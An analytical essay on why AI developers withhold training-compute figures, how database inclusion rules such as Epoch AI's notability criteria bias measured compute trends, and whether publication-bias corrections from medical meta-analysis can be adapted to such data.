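Suppose ten sellers have products of quality 1 to 10. If nobody discloses, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so the sellers with 6 or more do better by disclosing. Buyers then realise that the remaining products average only 3, and the sellers with 4 and 5 disclose too. The average of the undisclosed products falls to 2, and the seller with 3 discloses. It then falls to 1.5, and the seller with 2 discloses. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers can infer that the one undisclosed product has quality 1.

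If this argument worked for training compute, developers would withhold almost no figures, and an analyst could replace each missing one with the least flattering value. Ritchie points out that companies already have to know their training compute for regulatory reporting, so the first premise holds, but the others mostly fail.

Disclosure has drawbacks for developers, mainly because competitors read it too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates data on how companies use their compute as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources relative to its rivals and how productive its research is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) likewise suggests that industry researchers may leave out hardware details to avoid exposing their companies' capabilities.

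A cost of disclosure stops the unravelling partway. If disclosing costs each of the ten sellers the equivalent of 2 quality points, those with 6 or more still disclose. The remaining five average 3, and the best of them would net 5 − 2 = 3 by disclosing, so it gains nothing from doing so. In this example, the five that stay silent are the worst half because the cost is the same for every seller. A frontier developer probably has more to lose from disclosing than a small one, since rivals care more about how it trains its models. The best sellers can then be the ones that stay silent.

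Developers also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the size of a run. A company may have a blanket policy against publishing technical details, or may not think the paperwork is worth the effort. Wan and colleagues find that companies which prepare their own transparency reports score considerably higher on transparency. Lawsuits may also discourage disclosure. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a developer worried about similar claims has reason to say little about its training data, including how many tokens it used.

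Such causes make silence less damaging and therefore more attractive. If disclosure is again free, but company policy forbids half of the sellers at every quality level from disclosing, buyers can't tell a seller under such a policy from one with something to hide. The unravelling then stops when buyers infer an average quality of about 4.6 from silence, and sellers of quality 1 to 4 who are free to disclose choose not to. An analyst who assumed the worst about every silent seller would be wrong about most of them.

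The third premise is weak for closed models. Outsiders can check a claim about an open model against the model's weights, but they have no comparable check for a closed one. Readers may not believe even a truthful figure, so a developer gains less from disclosing it than the theory assumes.

The transparency scores fit a market in which unravelling has stalled. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score better, especially on the resources behind their models, where they average around five times as many points as the rest. This may be because business customers ask more questions, which would lend some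 support to the theory in which buyers press for information, but there is no sign that they press for training compute in particular.

### Large runs and efficient runs

The fourth premise, that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, fails most clearly. A large training run may impress investors and recruits but also attract attention from regulators and people worried about energy use. A small run may suggest that the developer lacks resources or, if the model is good, that it is technically brilliant. Without an agreed worst case, an analyst doesn't know whether to replace a withheld figure with a high number or a low one.

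Developers may hide their largest runs. Publishing the compute of a record run shows competitors how much the developer is willing to spend and can confirm that a legal threshold applies. This motive is compatible with OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4 and with the fact that figures are now missing mainly for leading closed models.

Developers may instead be hiding efficient runs. Rivals can already test a released model's abilities. If they also learned that it took a third of the compute they had expected, they would know that a better method existed and might look for it. In December 2026, Anthropic said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's compute. This shows that some models with undisclosed compute used less than people assumed, but not that Anthropic withheld the figures to hide its efficiency from rivals.

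An efficient model can still be a large one, however. Suppose that outsiders expect a leading closed model to have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it really took 8 × 10²⁵. The true figure is just over a quarter of what they expected, but it is still about 24 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a prominent open model. An analyst who drops the closed model for lack of data will therefore get an average that is too low, but filling in the expected figure will make the average too high.

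The motive for secrecy therefore doesn't determine the direction of the bias. Averages that use only the available figures are probably too low under either motive, because the leading models probably used more compute than the typical model with a figure. Estimates for the leading models themselves could be too high or too low.

### Disclosures that flatter

Developers that publish numbers can choose the ones that suit them. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of building a leading AI model. If the excluded work was in the range that Cottier and colleagues estimate for other developers, the total would be between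 about $7 million and $22 million at the same rental price, not including salaries or the cost of owning the chips.

The number for the final run itself looks credible. DeepSeek also published the token count, 14.8 trillion, and the number of parameters active for each token, 37 billion. Counting operations gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. At the H800's peak 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, the operation count implies a utilisation of 35%, which is typical. The true utilisation was lower because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed. The two methods give similar enough results to make a large understatement unlikely.

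DeepSeek-V3 is a problem for a compute trend mainly because DeepSeek chose to publish the figure. A company has a good reason to describe an impressively cheap run in detail, but not an expensive run of similar quality. If many developers behaved this way, the disclosed models would be unusually cheap for their abilities. DeepSeek has since disclosed less. In Islam and Zaman's audit, its first three entries each score 6 out of 24, and the next three score 5, 4 and 3.

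xAI, the developer of Grok, has advertised size instead. It promoted its Colossus data centre in Memphis as a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips built in 122 days and soon doubled to 200,000, and it launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with the boast that Colossus had ten times the compute behind earlier leading models. Yet xAI shares the lowest score in the Transparency Index and received no points for basic information about its model.

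A chip count alone isn't enough to calculate a model's training compute. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days and 3.4 × 10²⁶ in 100 days, and xAI could have used some of them for other work. OpenAI has similarly disclosed its total computing capacity but not the compute used for individual models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Investors can see from these figures that OpenAI is growing quickly, but they can't tell how much of the capacity went into any one model.

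Publicity about hardware can also affect which model appears to have used the most training compute. Grok 4 has the highest known figure in Epoch's data, and xAI had given outsiders plenty of hardware details to work from. If a competitor used more compute but said nothing about its chips, its model might have no compute figure at all, and Grok 4 would still rank first.

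## How database inclusion rules shape the trend

Even a fully disclosed model affects a compute trend only if a curator includes it in the sample. For most published trends, the curator is Epoch AI and the sample is its list of notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, 1,128 of the 3,731 models in the database were classed as notable as of November 2026. Stanford HAI uses the same group for the model section of the AI Index, so Epoch's criteria also affect the Index's findings.

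### What makes a model notable

To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation and must be a trained system that learns from data. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the stricter criteria for notability. As of June 13, 2026, a model had to meet at least one of these:

- over 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
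- over one million monthly active users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch's staff

When a developer trains several sizes of a model, Epoch prefers to list the one that used the most compute.

The cost criterion and the preference for the largest version both select directly for high compute. The state-of-the-art criterion does so indirectly, because the best models in a field often take a lot of compute. Small models in specialised fields can still meet that criterion, and staff can add a model because it performs well for its cost.

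Listing only the largest version of each model raises the trend line. Epoch AI gives the compute of three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 as 7.2 × 10²³, 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest is almost seven times their geometric mean of 5.6 × 10²⁴. If model families span a similar range every year, listing only the largest doesn't change the growth rate. It may even keep the growth rate accurate, since including every size would understate growth if developers used to release one size and now release three. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, gives a different reason for leaving smaller versions out of statistics: they would give one architecture too much weight.

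### How the criteria have changed

The citation threshold used to be 1,000. Sevilla and colleagues used that number in 2022 for older models, but chose models from 2020 onwards subjectively because the criteria were hard to apply to such recent work. The 2024 guide also had a threshold of 1,000 and no cost criterion. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning) listed thresholds of 1,000 citations and a flat $1 million in cost. Epoch AI still referred to 1,000 citations on May 30, 2025.

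The increase to 5,000 therefore probably came between May 30, 2025 and June 13, 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention it, but as of May 2026 the *Changelog* had no entries after July 2025. Epoch AI's FAQ still listed the old number in July 2026. The 1% rule is probably recent too, since Kumar and Manning's list doesn't include it.

Epoch doesn't appear to have said whether it removed the notable label from older models with 1,000 to 5,000 citations. Its list of notable models grew from 796 in the copy Cottier and colleagues used in 2024 to 1,128, so additions outnumbered any removals.

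Whether the older models kept their label affects the direction of the bias because, as Sevilla and colleagues note, less-cited papers tend to describe cheaper experiments. If the older models kept it, the early years contain small models of a kind that the later years lack, and measured growth is too fast. If Epoch applied the new threshold to every year, most of the small models it removed would be older ones, because papers take years to collect even 1,000 citations. Removing them would raise the average for the early years and so lower measured growth.

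Suppose the older models kept their label, and that models with 1,000 to 5,000 citations made up 40% of the list and typically used a tenth of the compute of the others. Excluding them would raise the geometric mean of compute by a factor of 2.5. If the new threshold kept them out of only the last three years of a trend, true growth of 4.5x a year would appear as 4.8x a year in a 15-year trend, or 5.7x a year in a six-year trend.

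### Why a moving cutoff matters

Under the 1% rule, the cost cutoff can rise over time. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, at $40 million. One per cent of that is $400,000, so the $1 million minimum would still have applied. They projected that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which would raise the cutoff to $10 million.

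A rising cutoff can create a trend of its own. Suppose that the sizes of large training runs follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. Of the models above a cutoff c, the share that also exceed some larger value x is then:

(c ÷ x)ᵅ

Here α describes how quickly models become rarer as size increases. If α is 0.5, 32% of the models above any cutoff exceed it tenfold, and 10% exceed it a hundredfold. The average for the models above the cutoff is:

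average log₁₀(compute) = log₁₀(c) + 0.434 ÷ α

The last term doesn't depend on the cutoff. When α is 0.5, the geometric mean of the included models' compute is always 7.4 times the cutoff, so if the cutoff rises fivefold a year, the mean does too.

A rising inclusion cutoff would create an upward trend in training compute even if the distribution of model sizes stayed the same every year. If the cutoff started at 10²² FLOP and rose fivefold a year, the average included model would use 7.4 × 10²² FLOP in the first year, 3.7 × 10²³ in the second and 1.8 × 10²⁴ in the third. The number of included models would fall by 55% a year, so a falling count is one warning sign, although growth in the total number of models could hide it.

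A cutoff that rises too slowly makes the trend understate growth. Computing performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so a fixed cutoff of $1 million rises only 1.49x a year in FLOP. If training compute follows a power law, average compute above the cutoff also grows 1.49x a year, even if every developer's models grow 5x. A cutoff set at 1% of the cost of the most expensive model rises faster. If that model's cost grows 3.5x a year, the cutoff rises 5.2x a year in FLOP.

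Training runs can't follow an endless power law, because there is always a largest run. In data from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning found that each tenfold increase in model size came with roughly ten times as much total compute. This implies about equal numbers of models in each order of magnitude, up to the largest run. On a log scale, the average model above a cutoff is therefore halfway between the cutoff and the largest run, and its growth factor is the geometric mean of their growth factors. If the largest run grows 5x a year, a fixed $1 million cutoff gives growth of 2.7x, while the 1% rule gives about 5x. Switching from the fixed cutoff to the 1% rule could therefore look like an acceleration. However, Kumar and Manning fitted this pattern to notable models, so the notability criteria may have helped produce it.

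These calculations overstate the effect on the full notable list, because a model below the cost cutoff can still qualify if it has enough citations or users. If 30% of the listed models qualified on cost alone and their average grew 5x a year, while the average of the rest grew 3x, the combined rate would be 3.5x. Epoch records which criteria each model meets, so an analyst could remove the models that qualify only on cost and refit the trend. Some of those labels may rest on rough judgements, since only 225 models in the database have a cost figure.

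Adding or removing smaller models also wouldn't change how fast the largest known training run grew, which Epoch estimates at 4.2x a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025.

### Models that arrive late

Some gaps in the notable list are temporary. Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but less prominent ones can take months, and a paper may need years to reach the citation threshold. Epoch found evidence of this lag when it compared its 2025 database with a copy from a year earlier, in which the number of notable models per year appeared to start falling sooner.

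Large models usually qualify for the database immediately, while small ones may qualify only after they gain citations or users. Average compute for the latest year is therefore too high at first, and growth looks too fast until the small models are added. Kumar and Manning noticed that the 2024 data contained few low-compute models, so they used only the 296 models from 2017 to 2023. This reduces the effect of the lag, but it also discards the newest data, from a period when developers were disclosing less.

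Reporting lag makes it harder to forecast the number of new models. In Epoch's highest scenario, lag explains the whole decline since 2021 in notable models with compute figures, and the earlier growth of 25% a year continues, giving 310 new models in 2030. Extending the average growth since 2010, 18% a year, gives 162, and a straight-line trend gives 68.

Kumar and Manning forecast model counts by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They warn that the median is probably too low because the list of notable models leaves out many smaller models.

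As a possible correction, Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a larger share of the compute. Each tenfold increase in model size then came with three to five times as much total compute, instead of about ten times. The median number of models rose from 165 to 359 above 10²⁵ FLOP and from 81 to 113 above 10²⁶, but barely changed above 10²⁷, going from 27 to 26. This pattern would be expected if the list mainly misses models far below the frontier. The size of the correction is a guess because they had no data on the missing models.

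The original method's 90% intervals contained all the observed counts for 2020 to 2023. But those counts came from the same list of notable models, so this check could not detect models that the list had missed.

### How much the choice of sample changes the result

Analysts have drawn different samples from Epoch's data. Sevilla and colleagues separated unusually large models from the rest, while Cottier and colleagues kept only models that were among the ten largest at release. When Epoch AI compared Chinese language models with others, it dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to meet it.

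| Trend | Sample | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, 2016–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | All 79 models | 3.5x |
| | 60 regular-scale models | 4.1x |
| | 19 large-scale models | 2.2x |
| Training cost, late 2015 to 2023 (Cottier and colleagues) | 41 models in the top 10 at release | 2.4x |
| | 22 of these, without Google's TPU chips | about 3x |
| Compute, Chinese language models (Epoch AI) | Top 10 at release | 2.9x |
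| | Largest only | 3.1x |
| Compute, other language models (Epoch AI) | Top 10 at release | 4.8x |
| | Largest only | 4.2x |

Sevilla and colleagues decided by eye which models belonged to the large-scale group, then chose a statistical threshold that matched their decision. When they moved the threshold, the doubling time for the large models stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months. They also removed five unusually small models, many of them from new areas such as poker.

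Two models that play the board game Go, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, had a large effect on the estimated trend. Sevilla and colleagues excluded them and found that the compute used in the largest training run had grown 3x a year since 2016. Including them lowers growth to 2x a year according to the paper's text, or 2.7x according to its table. Epoch also excluded both models from its comparison with China.

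The choice of period mattered even more. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew 4.3x a year from 2012 to 2022 across all the models in their dataset. When they ended the trend in 2017, close to the period covered by OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, growth was 9.5x a year. The difference in dates may therefore explain much of the disagreement with OpenAI's earlier figure.

Cottier and colleagues began with 276 models that had compute estimates, and their top-10 rule left 41. In one version of the analysis, they also left out models trained on Google's TPUs, because Google doesn't sell the chips and their cost is harder to estimate. Growth was faster in that version, which could be due to removing poor cost estimates, Google's models, or both.

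Another result in the same paper suggests that its growth estimates depend on which models are included. If the cost of a run grows 2.4x a year and training time grows 1.2x, the cost of buying the hardware should grow about 2x. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5x, and attribute the gap to the two analyses using different models.

Top-10 rules also have a moving cutoff, but the largest runs determine it. These rules are therefore suitable for tracking the frontier but not for describing the average model. The number ten is a choice. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those among the ten largest when released, while *Records* uses the five largest.

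The method of fitting the trend line also affected the comparison with China. Epoch allowed the growth rate to change partway through if each segment had at least ten models. Lowering the minimum to five reduced growth outside China from 4.8x to 4.4x a year. Using a single standard measure of fit to choose between trend lines would have raised Chinese growth from 2.9x to 3.5x a year. At that rate, Chinese models would need about 1.5 years, instead of two, to reach the compute level that non-Chinese models had at the time. Adding 11 models with compute guessed from benchmark scores made no noticeable difference.

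### Coverage of the largest public runs

The best argument for curated data is that it includes nearly all of the largest public models, which are hard to miss. According to Kumar and Manning's fit, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all the training compute on the 2023 list. Omitting small models therefore has little effect on total training compute, even when it greatly reduces the number of models.

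Epoch also searches directly for large runs. To find public models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it reviewed all recent releases from seven developers with enough hardware, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, and looked more briefly at others. It then checked benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models. Leaderboards are good for finding capable models from little-known developers, but they could miss a large run that produced a poor model.

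Coverage is less complete for compute figures. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) identified 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it but lacked confirmed training details. Epoch found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical compute estimate, so a trend line could use at most 25. Epoch rated only nine of those 25 estimates as high-precision.

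## Whether publication-bias corrections from meta-analysis carry over

Medical researchers have dealt with selective disclosure for decades, because drug trials with disappointing results often stay unpublished, and statisticians have developed several corrections for the resulting bias. In their standard form, none of these corrections works on AI compute data, because each relies on features of clinical trials that training runs lack. Some of the underlying ideas are still useful, and medicine is a rare case where researchers could compare the published record with the complete one.

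### Meta-analysis and the file drawer

A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same question into one estimate. Each study reports an effect, such as how much more patients improved on a drug than on a placebo, and a standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved that effect. Larger studies have smaller standard errors. The simplest meta-analysis gives them more weight:

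pooled effect = sum of (effect ÷ standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ standard error²)

Suppose a large trial finds an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one finds 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. The large trial gets nine times the weight, so the pooled effect is 0.24. A random-effects meta-analysis also allows the true effect to vary between studies, and estimates the mean and spread of those effects.

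The pooled effect is too high if journals print mainly the studies that found an effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the estimated effect is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce a result this extreme at most 5% of the time (a p-value of 0.05 or less). *In the Literature* (2009) cites a worst case that a psychologist described in 1979, in which the journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck and the other 95% sit in researchers' file drawers.

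Outsiders can rarely see unpublished results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) could include them because drug companies that want approval in the United States must report their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. It considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three appeared with results that matched the FDA's assessment. As a result, 94% of the published trials seemed positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The published effect was 32% larger than the effect in the FDA's data.

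Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Publication had inflated the effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. In the meantime, medical journals and then US law had begun to require companies to register trials in advance. The researchers think these rules played a major role in the improvement, but that lawsuits and publicity might have brought about much of it anyway. The inflation for the newer drugs disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

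### Corrections based on the funnel plot

Without a registry, analysts look for traces of selection in the published studies. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. The effects should scatter more widely on both sides of the average as the standard error grows, forming a funnel. Selection for significance removes part of the funnel. An estimated effect of 0.2 is significant if the standard error is 0.1, but if the standard error is 0.3, the estimate has to be at least 0.59. Small published studies therefore tend to report large effects.

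Egger's test, from 1997, checks for this pattern with a regression:

effect ÷ standard error = β₀ + β₁ × (1 ÷ standard error)

If journals publish everything and the true effect is unrelated to study size, β₀ is zero on average and β₁ is the average effect. A β₀ clearly different from zero suggests selection.

PET-PEESE uses a similar line to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would find. PET, the precision-effect test, fits effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error and takes b₀ as the corrected average. PEESE replaces the standard error with its square, so the curve flattens among the most precise studies. Selection has little influence on those studies when the true effect isn't zero. Analysts usually start with PET and switch to PEESE if b₀ differs significantly from zero.

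Trim and fill assumes that the funnel would be symmetric if no studies were missing. An analyst estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side, removes that many of the most extreme studies from the other side, and recalculates the centre. The analyst repeats these steps until the estimated number of missing studies stops changing, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each one.

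These methods can miss severe bias even in medicine. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no asymmetry in plots of the published trials for any of the 12 drugs in the 2008 antidepressant dataset. But for every drug, the effect was 10% to 41% smaller in the FDA data than in the journals.

### Corrections that model the chance of publication

A selection model describes both the effects researchers find and the chance that each result is published. Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea developed the standard version in the 1990s. Its weight function gives the relative chance of publication for each range of p-values. In the simplest form, significant positive results have a weight of 1 and all others share a lower weight. Analysts then estimate the average effect, the spread of true effects and the lower weight by finding the values that together make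 the published results most probable.

In the Copas model, the chance of publication depends on precision instead. Each study has a publication score:

score = a + b ÷ standard error + random term

In this model, a study is published if its score is above zero. The score's random term may be correlated with the study's own error, in which case, among equally precise studies, those with effects that are large by chance are published more often. The model is related to the Heckman models used for missing data in economics. Published studies provide little information about the parameters a and b, so analysts usually repeat the calculation for a range of values.

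Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, worked out when the weight function can be estimated from published results without assuming its shape. One method uses replications. If two teams measure the same effect equally well, a significant first result and an insignificant second should occur as often as the reverse. If published originals show the first pattern far more often than the second when paired with their replications, the imbalance gives the relative chance that significant and insignificant results are published. In data from experimental economics and psychology, significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

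Andrews and Kasy's other method needs only the original studies, provided that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error. The results of imprecise studies should then look like those of precise studies with extra noise, and any other difference suggests selection. They also show that Egger-style regressions are a valid test for the absence of selection under these conditions. But the "corrected" average from these regressions can mislead, because selection makes the relationship between the estimated effect and the standard error nonlinear.

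Simulations are the main test of the corrections, since the analyst knows the true answer. The most influential simulation study is *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* by Carter and colleagues (2019). It varied the number of studies, the average effect, the spread of true effects, the strength of selection and the amount of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until a result becomes significant), as *A Deep Dive Into Carter et al.’s (2019) Evaluation of Meta-Analytic Methods* (2025) describes. No method was consistently best. Carter and colleagues recommended reporting several methods and explaining which conditions would make each one fail. Reed (2020) compared eleven estimators in 1,620 simulated settings, including some from Carter and colleagues, and found that the ranking also depended on the performance measure.

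Selection models can also be unreliable with small samples. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, note that the models often give unstable results in meta-analyses of typical size. When they fitted such models, they used only meta-analyses with at least 40 studies. Cottier and colleagues estimated the best-known trend in training costs from a sample of about that size, 41 models spread over eight years.

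### How compute data differ from clinical trials

A meta-analyst treats differences between studies partly as error around a shared answer, but compute figures differ mainly because developers trained different models. Epoch AI's list for 2010 includes an image model from Montreal at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in May and a language model from Johns Hopkins at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in September. The second figure is about 150 times the first, and both may be right, so averaging them doesn't give a better estimate of either.

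A random-effects model partly avoids this objection, because it requires only that the true values come from a common distribution. An analyst could assume that the log compute of all runs at a given date varies around a trend line, but the shape of that variation is hard to specify. Kumar and Manning considered fitting a standard distribution to past models and extending it into the future, but decided against it, partly because it was unclear whether any fitted the data.

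The trim-and-fill method treats asymmetry as evidence of missing studies and fills in mirror images of the unmatched ones. Lists of AI models are naturally asymmetric, because small models can be tiny but budgets limit the largest. Suppose one year's models centre on 10²⁴ FLOP and include one at 10²⁰. The method would add its mirror image, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 20 times as large as Grok 4's, even if no such run existed.

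Standard errors also mean something different for compute estimates. In a trial, the standard error comes mostly from the number of patients, which the researchers choose beforehand. A developer that counts the operations in its own training run has almost no comparable error, whereas outsiders must estimate the total, which introduces error. An analyst could convert Epoch's confidence grades into standard errors of about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 log₁₀ units for "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative". But these grades mostly reflect how much the developer disclosed.

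The funnel methods also require the grades to be independent of size, which is unlikely because developers of leading closed models publish the fewest details. Suppose that open models average 10²⁴ FLOP with "Confident" estimates and closed models average 10²⁶ with "Speculative" ones. Suppose also that no model is missing and every estimate is right on average. PET would still draw a line through the two groups and extend it to a standard error of zero, giving a "corrected" average of about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the open models' average.

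An analyst can't check this premise from the disclosed figures alone. Mathur and VanderWeele point out that selection creates a correlation between effects and standard errors among published studies, even if the full set had none. They recommend judging the premise on its plausibility, and it isn't plausible for compute data.

Compute data has no equivalent of the p-value. Statistical significance affects publication because researchers in many fields share a well-known threshold for what counts as a finding, but nobody tests a training run against zero compute. Legal thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are the closest substitute, but they took effect recently and cover only some developers. They also don't establish whether larger or smaller runs are more likely to be disclosed. Mathur and VanderWeele's method requires the analyst to know which results publication favours, but one developer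 may hide a run because it was large and another because it was surprisingly small.

Funnel methods also assume that the most precise studies are published whatever their results, because the corrected average depends most on those studies. This is often reasonable in medicine, where a trial with thousands of patients is hard to leave unpublished. In compute data, the average would instead depend most on smaller open models, because the largest models most often lack a compute figure.

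Most corrections assume that each decision to publish is independent of the others. Turner and colleagues warn that this assumption is doubtful even for drug trials, because companies often have a publication strategy that covers all of their studies. It is more doubtful for frontier AI, where a few companies train most of the largest models. If OpenAI decides to stop publishing compute figures, that one decision affects all of its later models. Ten such models may therefore provide little more evidence about disclosure than one.

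### A weight function for training compute

Of all these methods, the weight function is the easiest to adapt, because an analyst can make the chance of disclosure depend on compute and drop the p-value. Let y be the log₁₀ of a run's compute, f(y) the distribution of all runs, and w(y) the chance that a developer discloses a run of that size. The distribution of the disclosed runs is then:

g(y) = f(y) × w(y) ÷ ∫ f(u) × w(u) du

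The integral is the overall share of runs that developers disclose, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit the model, the analyst looks for the f and w that maximize the product of g(y) across all disclosed runs.

Suppose that log₁₀ compute is normally distributed with a mean of 25.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that developers disclose runs above 10²⁶ FLOP a quarter as often as smaller ones. About 15.9% of all runs are above 10²⁶, but they make up only 4.5% of the disclosed runs:

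(0.159 × 0.25) ÷ (0.159 × 0.25 + 0.841) = 0.045

An analyst who sees this 4.5% can explain it without assuming selective disclosure. If the mean of log₁₀ FLOP were 25.15 and developers disclosed runs of every size equally often, 4.5% of disclosed runs would also exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The typical run would then be 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of 3.2 × 10²⁵.

The individual figures contain more information than the share above the threshold, but a dozen of them are not enough to settle the matter. The last column of this table shows how strongly 12 disclosed figures would typically favour the true explanation over each rival:

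| Explanation | Mean | Standard deviation | Disclosure above 10²⁶ | Share of disclosed runs above 10²⁶ | Typical odds for the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large runs often withheld (true) | 25.5 | 0.5 | A quarter as often | 4.5% | |
| Smaller runs, no selection | 25.15 | 0.5 | Equally often | 4.5% | 7 to 1 |
| Less varied runs, no selection | 25.40 | 0.43 | Equally often | 8% | 1.3 to 1 |

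Odds of 7 to 1 are suggestive, but they hold only if the analyst already knows the standard deviation. If it is unknown, a slightly narrower distribution fits the data almost as well as the true one, and it takes about 120 disclosed figures for the typical odds to reach 20 to 1. The runs would all have to come from the same period, or the analyst would have to estimate the growth rate as well. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of public models above 10²⁵ FLOP had only 25 numerical estimates.

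The fit can also fail. In this example, about 58% of samples of a dozen disclosed runs would include none above 10²⁶. The data are then most probable when w is zero above the threshold, whatever the mean and standard deviation. The resulting estimate would be that developers never disclose large runs, when they sometimes do.

The deeper weakness is that g stays the same when f is multiplied by any positive function of compute and w is divided by the same function, so more data would not help. A shortage of disclosed large runs can always mean either that developers hide them or that few exist. The analyst in the example can tell these apart only by assuming that f is normal, which is hard to justify given Kumar and Manning's doubts about standard distributions.

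Andrews and Kasy reach the same conclusion for a general case. Their method works because studies of the same effect can get different results by chance, and so differ in significance and in their likelihood of publication. If publication also depends directly on the true effect, the data can't identify that part of the selection. A developer knows its true compute when deciding whether to disclose it, so disclosure can depend directly on that figure. Replication wouldn't help either, because an exact recount of a training run would give the same number.

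An abrupt change in disclosure at a known threshold is easier to detect. Andrews and Kasy show that if the distribution of all results is smooth, a jump in the distribution of published results reveals a jump in the chance of publication. In the example, 100 disclosed runs would include about six between 10²⁵·⁹ and 10²⁶ FLOP and only one between 10²⁶ and 10²⁶·¹. If disclosure did not depend on size, those ranges would contain about five and four runs. This test doesn't need a normal distribution, but it needs accurate compute figures, since errors in even "Confident" estimates would blur the difference between such narrow ranges. A developer might also stop training just below 10²⁶ FLOP to avoid a legal duty, which would produce the same jump even if nobody had hidden a run.

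A fixed disclosure threshold would also make measured growth too slow for some years and then too fast. With the numbers above, the average disclosed run is too small by a factor of about 1.3 when the true average is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That factor rises to 1.9 as the true average passes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then falls almost to 1 by 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when nearly every run is above the threshold and developers disclose them all at the same low rate.

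### Work on AI data so far

No published study appears to have applied any of these corrections to AI training compute. The closest use of the methods is in *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning papers on running models efficiently. It considered funnel plots but did not use them because it counted how many papers reported an improvement and did not pool effect sizes. Instead, it compared how often improvements appeared in preprints and in papers with a named journal or conference, adjusting for model scale and year. A similar comparison for compute might show whether figures differ between blog posts and conference papers, but it would not cover runs that appear in neither.

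Researchers working with compute data have mostly responded to selection by widening the sample. Besiroglu and colleagues used two methods of estimating compute so they could include papers that reported only some details. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) studied 5,227 widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, where only 8% disclosed the number of chips used in training and 3% the running time. It filled gaps from configuration files and papers, and used regression as a last resort. This produces figures for many more models, but regression removes the bias only if the figures are missing at random.

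Epoch AI has checked its frontier trend for sudden breaks and changes in growth, and found no alternative that fitted robustly better than steady exponential growth. A sudden fall in disclosure could cause a break, so this result is weak evidence against such a fall during the period covered. A gradual fall would be harder to detect because it could look like steady growth at a lower rate.

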